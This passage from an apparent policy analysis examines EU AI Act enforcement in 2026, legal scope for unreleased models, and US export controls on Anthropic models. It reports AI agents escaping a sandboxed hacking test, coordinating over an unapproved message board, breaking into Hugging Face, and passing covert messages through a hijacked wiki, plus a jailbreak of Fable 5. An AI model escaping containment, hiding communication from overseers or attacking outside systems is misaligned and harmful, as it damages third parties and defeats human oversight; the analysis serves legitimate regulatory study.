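| First formal request | After about seven weeks, to X | After three weeks |
| Requests to a large group | After nearly five months, to 17 companies | After three weeks, to more than 30 companies |
| First formal proceeding | After less than four months, against X | None announced after four months |
| First fine | After more than two years, €120 million for X | None announced after four months |

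The AI Office was therefore quicker to request information and somewhat slower to open a case. Its early start is less impressive given that it had already spent a year talking to providers and knew which ones had failed to publish a summary. The lack of a fine after four months means very little, given how long the first fine took under the Digital Services Act.

The lack of a formal proceeding is a better ground for criticism, but the AI Office's job differs from the platform team's. The Commission's case against X dealt partly with things any user could see, such as the sale of blue check marks. A developer's security arrangements are hidden, so the Office has to obtain documents before it can know whether it has a case. Christoph adds that the platform team had a larger staff and years of experience enforcing competition law, while the AI Office had to start in a newer field.

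Christoph also argues that early proceedings can matter before they produce a fine. Some platforms that had treated the Digital Services Act as a formality took it more seriously once the Commission began asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. The AI Office's requests could have a similar effect on model providers, but probably only if providers expect consequences for an unsatisfactory answer.

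### Is expertise or law the tighter limit?

The Commission and some of its critics agree that the law is strong enough. On 9 October Virkkunen called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Office can already test models and restrict or recall dangerous ones. Benifei thinks the Office needs political backing, resources and technical expertise from the Commission. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, says the Commission's working methods are too slow for a fast-changing technology.

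If expertise is the main limit, the Commission can get some of it without hiring permanent staff. It can hire outside experts for an evaluation, and it can consult the Scientific Panel, whose 60 members it appointed on 1 June, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for deceptive behaviour. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its Lead Scientific Adviser. Few regulators can call on a group like this, and the Commission would need years to recruit so many specialists as permanent staff.

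The panel's members contributed questions for the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after a special meeting on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. They first met in person on 23 November, when they were still deciding the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

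Advisers can only partly replace staff. The panel's members serve two-year terms in a personal capacity and mostly work at universities, according to the European Commission. Even if all 60 gave the Office one day a week, their time would equal that of 12 full-time employees. Their independence also needs checking case by case, since Apollo Research, for example, has tested models for OpenAI. Christoph notes that the pool of independent evaluators qualified to test the most advanced models is even smaller than the Office's own staff. Abate, the Office's chief scientific adviser, is on the panel's list of members and so comes from the same small pool.

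When outside experts find, for example, that a model helps people break into computer networks, Commission officials must still decide whether the evidence is strong enough, choose a measure, write a decision and defend it in court against a company with excellent lawyers and engineers. Advisers can help with each step, but they cannot take the decision. Outside experts could therefore speed up testing considerably and still leave the Office short of people to act on the results.

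More expertise would not settle every legal problem either. Lawyers disagree about how far the Office's powers reach when a model causes harm before its release. Its power to evaluate models already on the European market is much clearer, and it can test those that pose systemic risk without waiting for an unsatisfactory reply. The law therefore does not easily explain why the Office has announced no evaluation of such a model. A shortage of testers and a lack of political will are both plausible explanations. According to Uuk's summary, The New York Times found that von der Leyen and the other commissioners had yet to decide whether to step up regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow.

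## The Hugging Face break-in and models that were never released

The dispute over harm that AI models cause before release began with a cyberattack in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its most capable models could attack computer systems. Without being told to, AI agents built on those models left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems on their own from start to finish.

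### The July incidents

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days on a message board OpenAI had not approved. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages there, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored, whereas early accounts held that they were after the answers.

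The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells in Europe, and a more powerful internal research model that OpenAI never released. OpenAI said the unreleased model was mainly responsible, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

The known damage was small. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. The company detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, but did not know whose models were behind it. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* recounts that it had logged more than 17,000 events and could only suspect a leading AI developer. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only after Hugging Face's disclosure. It announced its own role on 21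 July.

Anthropic then reviewed its own records, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*. It disclosed that its Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

### What the EU learned and what it asked

The public in Europe learned of OpenAI's role from a post on the company's website, and OpenAI staff presented many of the details at a security conference in Las Vegas on 5 August. Critics objected to relying on the company for this information. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, pointed out that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible for it. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, warned that the public may learn of the next case only if a developer again chooses to disclose it.

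The AI Office did not have to rely on the website, because OpenAI also disclosed the events to it, as Bastians and Herbosch note in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026). On 26 August the company published a 38-page technical report, on which it had worked with METR, Redwood and the security firm CrowdStrike, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026).

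That is more openness than the law clearly required, but a company's records have limits as evidence even when it cooperates. According to noze, 7% of the agent transcripts that METR examined were spoofed. An official who obtained those transcripts through a request for information would need to know which ones were spoofed. OpenAI also redacted parts of METR's report, although the investigators say they marked every redaction that mattered to their conclusions.

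The Commission first responded publicly on 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began. Senior officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). The August round of requests to AI companies followed. By 9 October the Commission had also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

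Uuk summarises the Commission's questions as a spokesperson described them. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission would say only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

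### The duty to report a serious incident

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025.

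The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. DLA Piper (2025) lists the four kinds:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Hugging Face break-in does not fit this list easily. Nobody was hurt, and a website for sharing AI models is not obviously critical infrastructure. The third kind seems the closest fit, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, but that depends on whether the five datasets contained personal data. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm. If the five days ran from Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, they ended on 21 July, the day OpenAI announced its role.

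A second OpenAI incident shows how much the duty depends on the company noticing and judging the harm itself. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, weeks after its leadership had learned of it, and then filed an incident report with the Commission.

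Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the report had arrived but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. Regnier said such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take. The Next Web points out that the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm. There is therefore no obvious deadline for reporting unintended model behavior that does no damage, although it may be the best warning of a later incident that causes harm.

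### Does the Act cover a model before its release?

OpenAI's duty to report also depends on whether the Act covered the models at all. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, combines this with the rule that only a company that places such a model on the EU market is its provider. On this reading, a research model that its developer never meant to release has no provider with duties under the Act. Article 2(8), which separately excludes research, testing and development, supports the same conclusion. Küsters concludes that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules and that the AI Office has no clear channel to learn of such cases. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, told Euronews that the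 Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

The other side argues that a company can place a model on the market without giving it to anyone. Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, exempts models used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines treat internal use that fails either condition as placing the model on the market, and Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* gives the same interpretation of both texts.

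This argument relies on recitals, which help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, and on guidelines, which are not binding. It also fits everyday use better than testing, because OpenAI was not providing a service to anyone when it tested its agents' hacking skills. The Commission nevertheless told MLex (2026) in September that internal use such as this testing might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

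Before the incident, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written for the testing organisation Apollo Research, examined whether the Act covers internal deployment, meaning use only inside the company that developed the model. It identifies four ways to read the Act's rules on scope so that they do. The main obstacles to these readings are the exclusion for testing before release and Article 2(6), which excludes AI developed and used solely for scientific research. A company that uses a model to build its next commercial product would find it hard to show that research was its sole purpose.

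In October, however, a Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". The Commission compared such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU.

The comparison makes sense as policy, since a model attacking a company's servers is no longer only a research project. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" for such cases. But the theory is hard to find in the Act's text, which defines making a model available as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI lost control of its model rather than supplying it to Hugging Face. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that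 an escaped agent had been put into service.

The Act's exception for testing in real-world conditions does not help much either. The Act defines this as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather reliable data, and OpenAI intended its test to stay inside a laboratory.

The Commission may have a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of their models as well as from their release and use. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI could answer that the article applies only to general-purpose AI models and that the Act's definition excludes a model still in research.

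### Why GPT-5.6 Sol makes this case easier

Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. One reason to think this incident was reportable is that OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance emphasises that this model is a released product, available in Europe, and that OpenAI already has duties to secure it and report serious incidents involving it.

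The research exclusions apply only before a model reaches the market, so they do little for a model already on the market, even when its developer uses it in an internal test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test. OpenAI could argue that this made the tested model a different one, but the argument seems weak because Article 55 concerns the model and not only the filters around it.

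If only the unreleased model had taken part, the Commission would have had to win the dispute over internal use or escape before it could require a report. A developer could avoid the duty by running its riskiest tests only before releasing a model, when it would normally run them anyway. Arnold and Llerena expect the problem to grow, because developers will often use more capable models internally than they sell to the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

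OpenAI could also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for what it did or failed to do in July. OpenAI's duties already applied then, but the Commission's enforcement powers began about three weeks after the break-in.

### One model in a California office

The readings differ most clearly when applied to a single model. Suppose that a company trains a model and runs it only on computers in its California office. No customer can use it, and the company has no plans to release it. Whether the EU's rules for models apply would depend on what the model does and on which reading a court accepted:

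| What the model does | Nothing counts before release | Internal use can count | Escape can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sits in an isolated test | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Writes code for a chatbot sold in Europe | Not covered | Covered if this is essential to the chatbot | Not covered |
| Decides which European customers lose their accounts | Probably not covered | Covered | Not covered |
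| Breaks out of a test and attacks a firm in Vienna | Not covered | Arguable | Covered |
| Breaks out of a test and attacks only a firm in Brazil | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |

The strict reading is the easiest to apply, but oddly, it would let the AI Office question the developer about an attack on the Vienna firm only if the model had been released, even though an unreleased model could carry out exactly the same attack. The third row is slightly uncertain even on this reading, because deciding on people's accounts is not research, though the company could still say that it never supplied the model to anyone. Those decisions might fall under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, which cover some output used in the EU.

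The reading based on internal use depends on the word "essential". The company could have managed without the model if it wrote only a few lines of the chatbot's code, but would struggle to claim this if the model wrote most of the code and checked the rest. To find out, the AI Office would have to ask the company how it used the model, and the company might refuse to answer because, in its view, the Act does not cover the model.

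The Act requires providers to assess risks and secure their models to prevent incidents. On the escape reading, however, it did not apply to the California model until the model had broken out, so the company could hardly have breached those duties beforehand. Its remaining duties would mainly be to report the attack and answer questions about it afterwards.

On any of these readings, the AI Office's strongest order would achieve little. Scannell told MLex that the Office cannot restrict models on the European market. Article 93 does give the Commission that power, but restricting a model has no effect if it is not on the market. The Commission could order the company to reduce a systemic risk and fine it for refusing, but it could not send anyone to California to check whether the company had obeyed.

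### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court, which he could do without an answer to any of these questions.

The suit relies on two general state laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law protects rights shared by a community or a large number of people, and Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. Neither law depends on whether a company has placed a model on a market. California also has a law on advanced AI with a reporting duty, but Arnold and Llerena argue that the break-in may not have met its conditions.

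Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Küsters's account of the conference presentation gives this some support. OpenAI had discovered an earlier version of the agents' message board and reset it, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days, before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic's incident supports the spokesperson's point, but the attack could still have been foreseeable even if other labs have the same problem.

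The attorney general's investigation, for which Bonta's office had served a subpoena on 30 September, produced information that OpenAI had not published. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of losing control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state still accuses it of obstructing the investigation. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, a government with direct authority over a company in its territory also had trouble getting full answers.

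California is asking for more than the AI Office could order for an unreleased model. It wants the court to make OpenAI stop the alleged unlawful practices, remove the danger to the public, pay back money it improperly obtained, and give up profits from the violations. It also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, the penalties for two defendants would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. They could be much higher if the court counted a violation for each customer the company misled.

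The court order would probably matter more than the penalties, because it would bind the company where it does business and a California court could enforce it directly. But the state has to win first, and a judge may not accept that tests inside a company amount to a public nuisance. A lawsuit also comes after the harm, and the two laws behind this one do not require OpenAI to tell California about its next incident or to let the state test a model.

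### Who had a right to be told?

No international body had a duty to investigate the July incidents or a right to be told about them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, lists the Hugging Face case in a public monitor of AI incidents. The OECD's entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is an AI-generated summary labelled as not representing the organisation's official views. The OECD cannot make OpenAI hand over records to check the summary.

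The organisation attacked may have a clearer duty to report than the developer whose model attacked it. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) says that an attack with no human attacker can still be a reportable breach of personal data under EU and UK data protection law. But that report goes to a data protection authority, and the victim may know little about the attacker. Hugging Face could describe what had happened on its servers, but it was OpenAI that confirmed whose models had done it.

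If the agents had instead broken into a bank in a country with no AI law, that country's government could have asked the United States for help under treaties on criminal investigations. But those treaties cover suspected crimes, and hacking is normally a crime only if a person intended it. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen has said that such incidents are often international and likely to recur, and is raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to Uuk.

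METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, including whether a particular training run encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR's own investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, and their access depended on the company's consent.

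## Claude Mythos, which Europe asked to test and Washington suspended

In the spring of 2026, three months before the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission spent weeks trying to get Anthropic's consent to test Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April and considered it better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, it had apparently found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker who learns of such a flaw before the software's maker fixes it can use it to break in.

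Anthropic therefore did not put the model on general sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that the programme began with 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and about 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name.

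### Brussels asks while London tests

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models by agreement with their developers, published its own results within a week of the announcement. It had built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and was the first model to complete all 32. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems.

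European authorities had much less information. Of the eight national cybersecurity agencies Politico contacted, only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, which had not let it test the model. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 17 April that the Commission was also in talks with the company, whose cybersecurity models were not yet available in the EU (Landauro, 2026, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*). By 11 May there had been four or five meetings but still no access, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026).

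That month OpenAI offered the Commission, European governments and businesses its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, along with briefings from its engineers. Anthropic declined to attend a European Parliament hearing on 6 May, citing short notice.

The Decoder says London got the model and Brussels didn't because the EU lacked technical capacity. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models, whereas the AI Office had struggled to hire. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, told Schaefer that the Office was "an unknown quantity" and that Anthropic might want only the best outside testers, to limit leaks and bureaucracy.

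Another possible reason was the White House. It told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give about 70 more companies access, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials cited security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). None of these accounts describes a veto aimed at the EU, but the objection would have made it harder to add any new partner.

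### A model that was arguably not on the EU market

LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Regnier promised in May that the Commission would get access "if needed" once its enforcement powers began. Until those powers began on 2 August, the Commission could only ask for access. Agence Europe reports in *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* that Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, also pointed to the coming powers at the May hearing.

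Even with those powers, the Commission would have had trouble regulating Mythos Preview. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not released the model on its market. The Act's duties depend on where a company supplies a model, not on whom the model could harm. Someone in Texas could use Mythos Preview to find a flaw in an operating system that a hospital in Munich runs, even if no one in Europe had access to the model.

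The Commission could have replied that, if one of the 40 unnamed organisations was in the EU, giving it access might have counted as placing the model on the market. Another possible reply, raised by CMS, is that the Act covers a model blocked in Europe if somebody uses it to hack European systems, but the Act's clause on output used in the EU covers only AI systems, not models.

CMS also thinks Anthropic could probably have relied on the exclusion for research and testing before release. But the exclusion may not apply, because the Glasswing partners were searching for real flaws in software that millions of people use, which looks more like ordinary use than an experiment.

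Regnier, the spokesperson, also argued that because Anthropic had signed the Code of Practice, it had to deal with risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". That does not fit easily with CMS's description of the main assessment under the code as something a company completes before placing a model on the EU market. Even on Regnier's reading, an obligation to assess risks does not give the Commission a copy of the model to test.

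At the end of May the talks seemed to have worked. Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May, and that weekend the company told the Commission it would let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that ENISA would be the first EU body with access. According to Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, the two sides then had to agree on how ENISA could use the model securely. They were still discussing this when the US government intervened.

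### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted Glasswing partners.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce. The company now needed a government licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and it risked criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, as News Times (2026) reports from a copy seen by Bloomberg. The requirement also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

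Lutnick's directive did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow weakness.

Export controls usually apply to goods such as weapons parts and advanced chips. The Commerce Department administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It normally changes the rules by publishing new ones, but it can also privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now requires a licence, effective immediately. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

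Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. The letter covered foreigners inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

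### Is using a model an export?

It is doubtful that Anthropic exports a model when it lets a foreigner use it. A customer in Paris who asks Fable 5 a question receives text, while the model's weights stay on a server.

Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the House would hardly have needed to do so if the law already covered remote access.

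The department could answer that access to a model gives away some of the technology, because a rival can put millions of questions to it and train a new model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds a problem with this argument. Skilled programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes that version. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make sharing ordinary software a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make access to a model one.

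Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests that the models' answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed for something like a cyberweapon. That reading would fit the text of the regulations better, but it would not obviously justify banning every foreigner, including those who want help with harmless tasks such as spreadsheets. The letter also concerned the models rather than particular answers.

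The department therefore seems to have had good authority over the weights and much weaker authority over ordinary use. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada made this argument in a lawsuit on 23 June. The legal weakness was of little help to Anthropic, which could not safely ignore the letter while a court decided. The government lifted the controls a week after the customer sued.

### The government's reasons and how little it explained

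The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify several software flaws. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Officials considered this serious. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak enabled a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed the company's response to the warning. A source close to Anthropic told the broadcaster that the government gave no details in its first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

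The two sides also disagreed about what the jailbreak could do. Officials told FOX Business that it unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws from the Amazon report and found that several less capable ones could also identify them. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

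Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic's position in an open letter. The government published no evidence for its view. If Anthropic's test was fair, Chinese military intelligence could already get most of what this jailbreak offered from a Chinese model, so withholding Fable 5 did little to keep those capabilities from it.

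Earlier disputes between Anthropic and the government made outsiders suspicious of the government's motives. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put the company on a national security blacklist. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out. However, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that later that month officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, though this was a request and not an order like the one Anthropic had received.

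Four members of Congress from both parties could not tell what standard the Commerce Department had applied. In a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026), they asked what technical tests the decision was based on, what the criteria were for reversing it, and whether other models had the same capability. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the 2018 law requires before it controls an emerging technology.

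Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, said at a hearing in July that other departments had not reviewed the order because "is informed" letters do not require such a review. S&P Global (2026) also quotes Kessler denying that the decision rested on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. Kessler said the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks" and attributed that evaluation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the same department.

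Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. Secrecy can be reasonable for a few days if publishing a jailbreak would help attackers use it. It is harder to defend keeping secret the legal grounds for a suspension or the test a company must pass to get its product back.

### How access returned

The government restored access to Mythos 5 first, and only for some users. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained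 under the controls.

On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, after almost three weeks. The company had trained a new filter that blocked the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often. It also promised the government early access to new models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

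The law firm Spencer Fane calls the result "a conditional reprieve". The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Neither side has disclosed the exact terms of those commitments, so Anthropic's summary is the only public guide to them.

Mythos 5 stayed restricted after the order ended. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government on giving more Glasswing partners, both American and foreign, access to the model. ENISA's access therefore still depended partly on Washington.

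### ENISA's test in September

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. This was five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model and more than three months after it made its offer. Negotiating the nature and scope of the access took months, and the American order added to the delay, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

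OpenAI moved faster, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA had earlier received GPT-5.6-Cyber, so they already had an arrangement to build on. The comparison suggests that ENISA could handle such a model securely once a developer was willing to provide it, but it offers little evidence of how well the agency could test one.

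The Next Web seems to overstate the AI Act's role when it treats ENISA's test as an early example of the Act at work. ENISA has no power over model providers under the Act, and the Commission credited its "constructive collaboration" with Anthropic. Glasswing exists to help defenders repair software, and ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence. The AI Office is responsible for the separate question of whether Anthropic has met its legal duties.

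The new powers may still have helped. By September the Commission could threaten to demand what it had been requesting since April. It has not said whether this made a difference. The dates are consistent with either answer, because Anthropic made its offer two months before the powers began and delivered on it five weeks after they began.

### What the Commission could have demanded after 2 August

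The new powers would have changed little for a model like Mythos Preview. Anthropic could have disputed that the model was on the EU market, and the court case might have lasted longer than the model remained important.

Mythos 5 is a much easier case, because Anthropic sells Fable 5 worldwide and has said the two share an underlying model. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, different filters do not obviously make Mythos 5 a different model. The Commission could therefore argue that the model behind Mythos 5 had been on the EU market since June. Anthropic might answer that the two are not identical, because some of Fable 5's safeguards come from training. Even then, the Commission could demand Fable 5's weights and have testers try to remove those safeguards.

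A formal evaluation under the Act would also let the Commission choose which configuration of Mythos 5 is tested. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which one ENISA is testing, and a version with more safeguards could make the model look less dangerous than it is.

ENISA did not receive Mythos 5.1, a newer restricted version, in September. The British institute had not received it either, according to a person Techzine describes as an insider. Britain's good relationship with Anthropic had put it months ahead of the EU in April, but gave it no right to the next version. The Commission may have such a right if 5.1 builds on a model already sold in Europe, but the AI Office had not publicly tried to use it by December.

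### A market regulator and a home state

The Commission can exclude a model from the market it regulates. The US government can act on Anthropic itself, because the company is based in the United States. In June, this allowed Lutnick to cut off European users' access to Fable 5 without consulting any European authority.

| | European Commission, since August 2026 | US Commerce Department, June 2026 |
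|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protecting health, safety and rights in the EU | Protecting US national security |
| Developers within reach | Any that place a model on the EU market | Those whose technology falls under US export law |
| Who loses access | Users in the EU | Foreign nationals everywhere, and in this case everyone |
| Warning to the company | Normally at least ten working days, less if urgent | A call the same day |
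| Explanation | Must state its reasons | Private letter citing legal grounds and a general risk |

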